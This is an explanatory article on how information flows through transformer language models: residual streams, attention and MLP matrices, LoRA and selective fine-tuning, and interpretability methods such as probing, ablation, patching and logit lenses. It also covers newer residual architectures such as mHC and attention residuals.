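# Which parts of a language model carry information forward through its layers, and where fine-tuning should act

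## The transformer layer, fine-tuning and the tests applied to both

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, that have the same design but different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, such as worked mathematics problems or one company's correspondence. It usually makes the model better at that material but often makes it worse at other things, an effect researchers call forgetting.

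Each layer holds several grids of weights (matrices) that do different work, so fine-tuning might be able to change only the ones that matter. Some researchers argue that a single matrix, the attention output projection, dominates reasoning. Researchers have also attributed much of the forgetting during fine-tuning to what the MLP, a different component, adds to the model's internal state. Judging these claims requires knowing what a layer computes and how experimenters find out what each part does.

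### One token through one layer

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a language model first looks up a vector for each token. In a mid-sized model, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. We call the last token's vector r(0). Each layer adds further vectors to r(0), and the running total is the residual stream. Every token position has its own residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all the layers communicate.

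A layer first normalises a copy of the stream, rescaling it so that the matrices always receive inputs of a similar size. The stream itself keeps its original values. Llama-style models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Early transformers normalised after each sublayer, but modern ones consistently normalise before it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

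The rescaled copy, x, goes into the attention sublayer, the only place where information crosses from one token position to another. Attention consists of parallel units called heads. In each head the query projection W_Q turns the current position's x into a query, and the key projection W_K turns the x at every position into a key. The dot product of the query with a key gives that position a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. With i for the current position, j for any position up to and including it, and d for the length of a query:

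A(i,j) = softmax over j ≤ i of [ (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d ]

The value projection W_V extracts a vector from each position, and the head averages these vectors using the weights A(i,j). The output projection W_O then takes the results of all the heads, laid end to end, and maps them back to the width of the stream:

a_i = W_O [ head 1, head 2, … ], where each head = Σ_j A(i,j) W_V x_j

The model adds this vector to the residual stream. In the Colosseum prompt, a head at "in" might put most of its attention weight on the landmark's position and move information about the landmark to "in".

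A second normalisation follows, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Most current open models use a gated version. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, gives the formula. With y for the newly normalised vector:

m = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate y) ⊙ W_up y )

The gate and up projections each expand 4,096 numbers into 14,336. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones towards zero. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so that each gate value scales the matching up value. The down projection maps the 14,336 products back to 4,096 numbers, and the model adds those to the stream as well. For layer l as a whole:

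r_mid(l) = r(l−1) + a(l), where a(l) = Attention(norm(r(l−1)))

r(l) = r_mid(l) + m(l), where m(l) = MLP(norm(r_mid(l)))

Substituting each layer into the next, all the way up a model with L layers, gives a plain sum:

r(L) = r(0) + [ a(1) + … + a(L) ] + [ m(1) + … + m(L) ]

After one last normalisation, the unembedding matrix turns r(L) into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because r(L) is a sum, an experimenter can multiply any single term by the unembedding matrix to see how much that sublayer raised the score of "Rome". Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. A term's share is exact only while the number that the final normalisation divides by stays fixed, and that number depends on the whole sum. A larger limitation is that the terms depend on each other. The attention output a(20), for example, depends on everything before it, so deleting m(3)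 changes practically every later term too.

### Matrices that read and matrices that write

Elhage and colleagues say a sublayer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" when it adds a result back. In these terms, five of the seven matrices read (query, key, value, gate and up) and two write (output and down). *Tending Towards Stability* (2024), a study of how small language models train, focuses on the two writing operations because they are the ones that update the stream. It also notes that a single head can write only to a low-dimensional subspace of the stream, while the MLP's write is full-rank.

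The distinction between reading and writing matrices is useful but easy to overinterpret. A reading matrix affects the stream only through the writing matrix of its own sublayer, so fine-tuning the query projection alone still changes what attention writes to the stream.

The matrices also differ greatly in size. The figures below are for a model with a stream width of 4,096, an MLP width of 14,336, and a key and value width of 1,024. Meta's Llama 3 8B has these dimensions, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and so does the 8B model in the Ministral 3 family.

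| Matrix | Role | Size | Parameters | Share of layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | reads | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 7.7% |
| Key | reads | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million | 1.9% |
| Value | reads | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million | 1.9% |
| Attention output | writes | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 7.7% |
| Gate | reads | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million | 26.9% |
| Up | reads | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million | 26.9% |
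| MLP down | writes | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million | 26.9% |

Each layer has about 42 million parameters in attention and 176 million in the MLP, so attention holds roughly 19% of the total. The key and value matrices are narrow because Llama 3 has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each key-value head. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists a head size of 128, which makes these matrices 8 × 128 = 1,024 wide. The 32 layers together have 6.98 billion parameters, and the embedding and unembedding matrices supply the remaining billion or so of the "8B".

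These proportions matter when interpreting experiments. When an experiment compares tuning the attention with tuning the MLP, the MLP has four times as many trainable parameters unless the experimenters correct for the difference. A claim that the attention output projection dominates some ability concerns less than 8% of each layer's parameters.

### Fine-tuning all the weights, some of them, or a low-rank addition

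Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Each matrix W becomes W + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same size.

Selective fine-tuning updates a chosen subset of weights and freezes the others. The subset might be all the down projections, the top few layers, or a single matrix in one layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, also counts a variant in which the other weights still train, but at a lower learning rate than the chosen ones. Freezing a matrix fixes only its values, so a frozen layer above a tuned one still produces different outputs because its inputs have changed.

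LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, restricts the form of the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and training two thin matrices whose product serves as the update:

W′ = W + BA

If W turns k numbers into d numbers, then A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and the rank r is small. In practice, a constant, α/r, scales the product BA. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, an engineer can add BA to W, and the model then runs as fast as it did before. For the down projection in the table, a rank of 16 means 16 × (14,336 + 4,096) = 294,912 trainable numbers instead of 58.7 million. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 for the query and value projections of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

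LoRA's update BA can be added to any subset of the matrices, so choosing LoRA still leaves open where to fine-tune. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights, froze the MLP "for simplicity and parameter-efficiency", and left adapting it to future work. The choice of rank also affects comparisons between components. With the same rank on all seven matrices, attention gets about a third of the trainable parameters, although it holds only a fifth of the layer's weights.

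### Probing: what a simple reader can extract

A probe is a small model, often linear, trained to predict some property from a network's activations, the vectors the network produces as it runs. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the probe as a function g that takes f_l(x), the representation of input x at layer l, and returns a property z.

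In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) fed user requests to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and saved the vector at the last prompt token after each of its 32 layers. They trained logistic regression probes on the vectors from 1,600 requests to predict, among other things, whether a request needs outside information and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. Using validation data, they picked layer 14 for outside information and layer 16 for changes in the world. On 920 test requests, the probes at those layers were right 97.3% and 99.2% of the time, respectively.

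Probe accuracies like these need a baseline, because a flexible probe can memorise the labels. Belinkov describes a control, devised by Hewitt and Liang, that retrains the probe on randomised labels to see how much of the accuracy remains. Linear probes tend to do well on this test, while non-linear ones tend to do badly.

Even with good controls, a successful probe shows that information is available at some point in the network, but does not show whether the model uses it. When Choo and colleagues gave models four examples and asked them to classify requests in words, the models did substantially worse than their own probes did on the same requests.

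Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe detects. They took a probe that detects true statements in Gemma 2 9B Instruct and broke the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how much the probe relied on them, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out data, the rates were closer, at 12.2% for features high on both lists and 8.5% for probe-only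 features, so the probe-only features seem to have a weak effect on the answer.

A model may also use information that a probe fails to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the model's count even though a probe could barely recover the count from them. In the final layer, the probe worked well, but the vectors at those positions no longer had any influence.

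### Ablation: what breaks when a part goes missing

Ablation intervenes on the running network. The experimenter replaces a part's output and looks at what the model can no longer do. The variants differ in the replacement:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros, so the part adds nothing to the stream.
- Mean ablation puts in the part's average output over many inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position.
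- Resample ablation puts in the part's output on some other input.
- Whole-layer removal skips both sublayers, so that r(l) = r(l−1).

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains why the choice of ablation method can matter. Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve whatever is constant, such as general grammar. Zero ablation also deletes the constant information, and can push later layers into states that never arose in training. The difference in results is sometimes small. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Zero ablation of these heads caused a 40.6% drop and mean ablation a 36.3% drop, compared with about 6% for five random heads.

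Removing whole layers is the crudest test, but it also has a commercial use. Mistral made the Ministral 3 models by shrinking a larger one, partly by deleting layers. It kept the layers whose output was largest relative to their input, then retrained the smaller model. Because of this retraining, good performance afterwards shows that the remaining layers can learn to compensate, but gives little evidence about what the deleted layers used to do.

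A large drop in performance after ablation shows that the behaviour depends on the ablated part in the network as it stands, but not whether the part is specific to that behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's own set hurt performance on that task, but ablating another task's set hurt it nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one method of finding the sets and 5.4 under the other. The sets overlapped heavily, mostly in the same MLP blocks.

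A small drop is also ambiguous, because other parts may compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes "backup" heads that become active only when an experimenter disables the head that normally performs the task, and cites a finding that these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

### Activation patching: moving one difference between two runs

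Patching is a more targeted intervention. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, an experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved one. The experimenter measures how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the test for every part of interest. Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, so a shift identifies the parts that handle *which* landmark it is. Mechanically, patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen source.

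Copying activations from the altered prompt into the normal run ("noising") tests whether a part is necessary. Copying normal activations into the altered run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. If the answer requires both part A and part B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only A doesn't help because B is still corrupted. If either part is enough alone, restoring A recovers the answer, but corrupting A does no visible damage. Patching one part at a time in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the mechanism.

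A successful patch shows that an activation carries a difference between the two prompts that affects the output, but not where in the network that difference arose. A late component can restore the whole answer simply because its saved value already contains what earlier components computed. The result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts, and control patches to unrelated states.

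A null result needs a control showing that the intervention can work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to change a model's answer by pushing its activations in a direction that a probe associated with a different answer. As a control, the same push was applied at the answer position, where it had the best chance of working, and it changed 0 of 400 answers. The paper draws no causal conclusion in either direction, which seems right given that the control failed.

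### Carrying information and being worth changing

Probing, ablation and patching examine a network without changing its weights. They are used to find which part carries the information a behaviour needs. Deciding which part to fine-tune is a different question, because the goal is the most improvement with the least damage.

The parts of a model that a skill depends on could easily differ from the parts that fine-tuning should change. Suppose a model fails at word problems because its early layers garble the quantities, while the later heads that do the arithmetic work perfectly. Ablating those heads would destroy performance, which would make them look important to the skill, even though they don't need fixing. A part that contributes little to a task now may also have room to learn something new. Finally, a map of one skill doesn't show which other skills share the same weights, and fine-tuning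 those weights could cause the model to forget them.

Zhang and colleagues organise their survey as a pipeline in which researchers first locate the parts responsible for a behaviour and then intervene on them, sometimes by fine-tuning only those weights. It is reasonable to expect that these are the right weights to fine-tune, but early evidence gave reason to check. Belinkov cites work by Tamkin and colleagues, who randomised the weights of particular layers when fine-tuning a model and found that the representations that probed well did not fully match the ones that mattered for fine-tuning. The direct test is to fine-tune the located part in one copy of the model and an equal number of weights elsewhere in another, then compare the two on the target task and on everything else.

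## The residual stream: what persists from one layer to the next

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream without replacing what is already there. Elhage and colleagues write that information persists in a subspace (a set of directions in the stream) unless another layer actively deletes it. What layer 3 writes is still part of the input to layer 30, even if the 26 layers in between do nothing with it.

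Every pair of layers therefore has a direct connection. If layer 3 writes with the matrix W_write and layer 30 reads with the matrix W_read, the product W_read W_write describes how strongly layer 30 responds to what layer 3 wrote, ignoring the rescaling by normalisation. Elhage and colleagues call these products "virtual weights". If the product is close to zero, what layer 3 wrote has almost no direct effect on layer 30.

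Space in the stream is limited, however. Elhage and colleagues consider a 50-layer model in which each MLP has four times as many hidden features as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many hidden features as the stream has dimensions, so their writes have to overlap. This may be why some parts of the model seem to clear space. Elhage and colleagues saw MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract what they detect. They also saw attention heads that attend mainly to the current token and write back the negative of what they read. They call these observations "hints", since these neurons and heads might delete information only in certain contexts.

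### A worked example in three dimensions

In a small example, the residual stream has three entries and the model has two layers. To keep the arithmetic short, each layer makes one read and one write, with no activation function. The token's starting vector is r(0) = (1, 0, 2). Layer 1 writes (0, 2, 0), so r(1) = (1, 2, 2). We let the middle entry mean "this landmark is in Italy".

Layer 2 normalises its copy of the stream first. The root mean square of the entries is √((1 + 4 + 4)/3) = 1.73, and dividing by it gives (0.58, 1.15, 1.15). Layer 2's reading matrix picks out the middle entry, 1.15, which comes entirely from layer 1. What happens next depends on layer 2's writing matrix:

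- **Use.** The matrix multiplies 1.15 by (1.73, 0, 3.46) and writes (2, 0, 4). The stream becomes (3, 2, 6), and the middle entry is still 2.
- **Cancellation.** The matrix multiplies 1.15 by (0, −1.73, 0) and writes (0, −2, 0). The stream goes back to (1, 0, 2), and no later layer can recover the landmark's country from this position.

| Stage | Stream | Length | Middle entry after normalisation |
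|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 2) | 2.24 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 1.15 |
| After layer 2, use | (3, 2, 6) | 7 | 0.49 |
| After layer 2, cancellation | (1, 0, 2) | 2.24 | 0 |

The "use" row shows that information can fade without being overwritten. The middle entry is unchanged, but the stream has grown from length 3 to 7, so the next reader gets 0.49 instead of 1.15. New writes lose influence for the same reason. A write of length 2 is 89% as long as the starting vector but only 29% as long as (3, 2, 6), so it changes the stream's direction much less. Later layers have to write longer vectors to have the same effect.

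Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for these effects in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten GSM8K problems. The stream's length grew rapidly with depth, and the writes' lengths grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the writes stayed about the same size through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers. Layers could in principle compensate by learning larger weights, but most training discourages this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

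They also measured the cosine similarity between what each layer wrote and the stream it was added to. A value of zero suggests that the layer is adding something new, a negative value that it is erasing existing content, and a positive value that it is strengthening it. The similarity was near zero at the first layer, positive for a short stretch, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it turned positive, and the later layers mostly strengthened existing content. Cosine similarity is a coarse measure of erasure, because a layer that shrinks everything slightly can have the same value as one that erases a single fact. It also doesn't show new content written at the same time.

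To test whether a later layer uses an earlier layer's output directly, Csordás and colleagues subtracted what the earlier layer had added to the residual stream from the later layer's input. They left the layers in between unchanged and measured how much the later layer's output changed. The effect was strong for some pairs of layers, including some that were not close together, so real models seem to use the long-range connections that the residual stream makes available.

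### Decoding the stream partway up

Because the stream is a running sum, an experimenter can stop the sum early and see what the model would predict at that point. In *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist did this for GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U to the stream after an intermediate layer, which amounts to setting every later write to zero:

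LogitLens(r(l)) = W_U norm(r(l))

The decoded predictions improved with depth. For text ending in "GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction at an intermediate layer completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers changed it to "autoregressive". In most cases the final answer was already among the top candidates by the middle of the network, and the remaining layers reordered them. In one exception, a passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers, even though the model could have predicted it by copying the earlier phrase.

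nostalgebraist offers two reasons why decoding works at all. With a residual connection, a layer can easily leave the stream's coordinates as they are. Weight decay also favours many small changes over one large one, because it penalises the squares of the weights: four changes of size 1 cost 4, while one change of size 4 costs 16.

The logit lens fails on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. Its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the average predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differ by only 0.0068 bits.

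Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer before decoding:

TunedLens(r(l)) = LogitLens(A_l r(l) + b_l)

The vector b_l approximates the average output of the later layers, and the matrix A_l translates the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues trained both to reproduce the model's final prediction, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't use. With this correction, the decoded predictions converged smoothly on the final one and tended to improve with each layer.

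An early write remains in the sum, but A_l is needed because the directions that represent a given kind of information drift with depth. A correction trained for one layer worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers and worse on distant ones. Fine-tuning, by contrast, barely changed these directions. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On a set of chat conversations, the LLaMA lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna itself, and on general text its error rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

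Gradual refinement of the next token is only part of what the stream carries, though. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which decodes what an activation makes the model more likely to output at any later point. It replaces A_l with a matrix of derivatives, averaged over a thousand prompts and over the current and later positions t′:

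J_l = average of ∂r_t′(L) / ∂r_t(l)

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the intermediate layers decoded to words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. Only the last few layers decoded to the next token, and roughly the first third were mostly unreadable. The middle of the stream apparently carries information about the model's intermediate work as well as a prediction of the next word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, while a LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports a failed replication on the much older and smaller GPT-2.

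### Removing, skipping and swapping layers

If a layer only adds to the stream, deleting it still leaves the next layer with a usable input. Csordás and colleagues review early studies that exploited this. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark found that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two neighbours, except near the bottom and the top. Across these studies, performance dropped mainly on mathematical tasks such as GSM8K.

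The sum also explains why swapping two neighbouring layers can be harmless. Let r be the residual stream entering the first layer, and let f and g be the functions that give what each layer adds to it. In the normal order, the result is r + f(r) + g(r + f(r)). If neither layer's output changes much when the other's is added to its input, both orders give approximately r + f(r) + g(r). Tolerance to swapping is therefore evidence that neighbouring layers often depend little on each other's output.

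Csordás and colleagues tested this dependence by skipping each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn. With w(l) for what layer l normally writes and w̄(l) for what it writes after the skip, they computed:

relative change = ‖w(l) − w̄(l)‖ / ‖w(l)‖

The changes reported here are the largest over all tokens and prompts, so they capture layers that matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers wrote to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less but affected the final prediction about as much. The later layers seem to make separate contributions to the output that don't build on one another.

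In a variant, the experimenters skipped a layer only at the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on the later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because only higher layers can carry what a layer writes to other positions, and a late layer has few layers above it. But the effect dropped abruptly near the middle, which suggests a change in what the layers do. Predictions decoded with the logit lens also started to approach the final prediction at about that depth, though this could partly reflect the lens's trouble with early layers, which a tuned lens would reduce.

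Harder problems did not seem to use more of a model's depth. Csordás and colleagues scored how deep the influential layers were, and the score hardly changed with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of reasoning steps a question needed. They also trained linear maps from the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread similar computation over more layers.

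Csordás and colleagues conclude that current models underuse the second half of their layers. There is good evidence for a division of labour between earlier and later layers, but "underuse" is harder to establish because the later layers matter so much for the current token. The pattern is also not inherent to transformers, since small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps of a calculation.

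A layer's usefulness also varies from token to token, and removing the layer for every token hides this variation. *What Layers When* (2025) trained gates that let individual tokens skip layers in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The method cut computation by up to 15–20% while keeping more than 90% of the accuracy on long-form reasoning. In instruction-tuned models, it matched the original quality with nearly 50% less computation. The gates allocated more computation to punctuation, the marker at the start of a text and words with important content. As with the retrained Ministral 3 models, these results show how much computation a model can learn to do without.

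### Self-repair

After an ablation, the later layers receive a different stream and write different outputs, which sometimes makes up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe are one example. Such a head could have another main function and just happen to write something useful when the usual output is missing.

An ablation can also have no visible effect even without a backup. In the version of the worked example where layer 2 cancels layer 1's write, setting that write to zero means that layer 2 reads zero and writes nothing, so the stream still ends up at (1, 0, 2). Layer 1 appears to do nothing, even though layer 2 read what it wrote in the original run. Normalisation can hide a little more of an ablation's effect. Deleting the 2 from (3, 2, 6) shortens the stream from 7 to 6.7, so the other two entries are about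 4% larger after the next normalisation than they would have been without the deletion.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose removing a part would lower the correct token's logit by D if all later writes stayed the same, and later layers recover a fraction c of this. The ablation then shows a drop of only (1 − c)D. At the 70% recovery that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, a measured drop of 3 would mean a direct contribution of 10. Ablation can also misrank heads, because two equally important heads will look very different if only one has a backup.

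Direct logit attribution holds the later writes fixed, which avoids this error but misses any effect a part has through later layers. It would attribute almost nothing to an early head that only supplies information to a later one. The two measurements are more informative together, because a large direct contribution with a small ablation effect is a sign of self-repair.

### The part of the stream that selects experts

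Different components of a model use different parts of the residual stream, and the router in a mixture-of-experts model is an easy one to study. Each layer of such a model has many smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of a single large one. The router is a matrix that multiplies the stream to give each expert a score, and only the few experts with the highest scores process the token.

Because the router is a single matrix, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, could split the stream exactly into a part that the router responds to and a part that it cannot respond to. With P_l for the projection onto the directions that layer l's router reads:

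r(l) = P_l r(l) + (I − P_l) r(l)

The router-visible part, P_l r(l), has at most one dimension per expert, or at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b.

Across six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters, the visible slice differed substantially from one layer to the next. The rest of the stream was much more stable, and its cosine similarity between neighbouring layers settled at 0.75 to 0.90. Probes trained on the visible slice identified the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35%. Probes trained on the rest of the stream identified the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time. The rest of the stream also held most of the information about a token's language, identity and position.

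The 35% is well above chance, which would be about 1% to 3% with an even spread across 32 to 128 experts, so Ye and colleagues understate it when they describe it as almost no information. The comparison between probes is also unbalanced, since the rest of the stream has at least 15 times as many dimensions as the visible slice.

They take the low similarity between the slices to mean that each layer rewrites the control signal, but the measurement doesn't establish this. Each layer has its own router, so the comparison is between P_l r(l) and P_l+1 r(l+1), which are slices in different directions and could differ even if the stream had not changed. Projecting both layers' streams onto the same router's directions would show whether the content had been overwritten. The results do show that successive routers read different parts of a mostly stable stream, and that much of the information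 relevant to the next router is already present one layer earlier, in directions the current router doesn't read.

### Architectures that change the sum

Some recent models replace the plain residual sum, which gives a test of how much depends on it. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, keep several parallel streams. With R for a matrix that has one row per stream, and F for an attention or MLP sublayer, each update is:

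R_new = H_res R + H_postᵀ F(H_pre R)

H_pre combines the streams into one input for the sublayer, H_post sets how much of the sublayer's output goes to each stream, and H_res mixes the streams with each other. The model learns all three. Every later H_res multiplies what an early layer adds to the streams, whereas in an ordinary transformer that contribution stays unchanged in the sum through the last layer.

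These multiplications compound, so a factor of 1.1 at each of 60 sublayers would enlarge a write about 300 times. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found that signals in a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections could grow by a factor of up to about 3,000. The training loss surged unexpectedly at around step 12,000.

Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces H_res to have non-negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to 1. Since the columns sum to 1, mixing leaves the total across the streams unchanged. Averaging the n streams therefore gives:

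average of R_new = average of R + (sum of the entries of H_post / n) × F(H_pre R)

The average behaves like an ordinary residual stream, which keeps earlier writes and adds new ones. The algorithm meets the constraint only approximately, but the largest amplification still fell from about 3,000 to 1.6.

| 27B model | GSM8K | BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain residual sum | 46.7 | 43.8 | 22.0 |
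| Hyper-connections | 53.2 | 48.9 | 26.4 |
| mHC | 53.8 | 51.0 | 26.0 |

Both alternatives beat the plain sum, so a transformer can work without preserving the residual stream exactly from layer to layer. The constraint mainly made training stable, though it also brought smaller gains on most benchmarks. Using four streams added 6.7% to the training time. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another language model, describes a modified mHC that also addresses H_post, because entries above 1 in H_post can repeatedly amplify what the sublayers write.

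It is less clear whether models make much use of the extra streams. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, trained small models with a variant of mHC and found that one of the four streams came to supply most of each sublayer's input and receive most of its output. Beyond the early layers, the streams hardly mixed. When they turned off the mixing in five of every six places, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and rose from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. On a different set of web text, however, the large model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15. Xie and colleagues had attributed most of the benefit of hyper-connections to mixing. The findings could differ because of model size, or the few remaining mixing steps may be enough.

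Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, found overlap between streams in a 781-million-parameter mHC model. They set two of its four streams to zero, then found that restoring one undid between 58% and 84% of the damage to the output on average across layers, depending on the streams. They saw no case where the model needed both. This redundancy is in what the streams carry, unlike self-repair, in which later layers respond to the damage. The two studies disagree about whether one stream dominates, but neither found much sign that the streams divide the information between them.

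Attention residuals, a design from the developers of the Chinese Kimi models, depart further from the plain sum. A late layer in an ordinary transformer receives all earlier writes with equal weight, and each one makes up a shrinking share of the total. The Kimi team call this dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) adds that layer 30 cannot single out layer 3's output from the sum. It can read only the directions that layer 3 wrote to, along with anything else written there. Attention residuals let each sublayer choose a weighted average of earlier outputs instead. With v_i for the output of sublayer i (and v_0 for the token's starting vector), *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to sublayer l as:

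input(l) = Σ_i<l α(l,i) v_i, where α(l,i) = softmax over i of [ q_l · RMSNorm(v_i) ]

The vector q_l is learned, and the weights sum to 1. This weighting changes how outputs persist and how they are cancelled. A sublayer can ignore an early output by giving it almost no weight, and a later sublayer can still retrieve it because the original remains stored. Adding layers also no longer increases the norm of the input, since a weighted average can't have a larger norm than its largest term.

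Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so the block version sums the outputs within groups of layers. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), each group has four layers, and each sublayer attends to the totals of the completed groups and the running total of its own group. The logit lens, direct logit attribution and the layer-skipping tests described above assume a single plain sum, so researchers would need to adapt them to include the learned weights in models like this one.

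## Attention: how information moves between positions

The residual stream carries information up through the layers at each token position, and only attention moves it between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the limits of a model without attention using a transformer with no layers, which can learn only which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Information passes through the layers in the stream at its source position until an attention sublayer carries it to a later position, where it continues through the remaining layers. The attention sublayer in layer 10 takes the output of layer 9 as its input, so it can carry only what the first nine layers have computed at the source position.

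### The two products inside a head

An attention head has four matrices, but they act in pairs. Writing out the dot product of a query and a key gives:

(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which determines where the head attends. Llama-style models also insert a rotation between the two matrices, and this rotation depends on the distance between the positions.

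The value and output matrices combine in a similar way. If we cut the output projection into one block of columns per head, W_O^h, we can multiply each head's result by its own block and add up the answers:

a_i = Σ_h W_O^h [ Σ_j A^h(i,j) W_V^h x_j ] = Σ_h Σ_j A^h(i,j) W_OV^h x_j, where W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V^h

Each head adds its own vector to the stream, independently of the other heads in its layer. The weight A^h(i,j) sets how much the head takes from position j, and the output-value product W_OV^h sets what it takes and in which directions it writes the result. In Llama 3 8B, the query-key and output-value products are both 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, but their rank is at most 128, the size of a head, so a single head can move only a small part of the stream.

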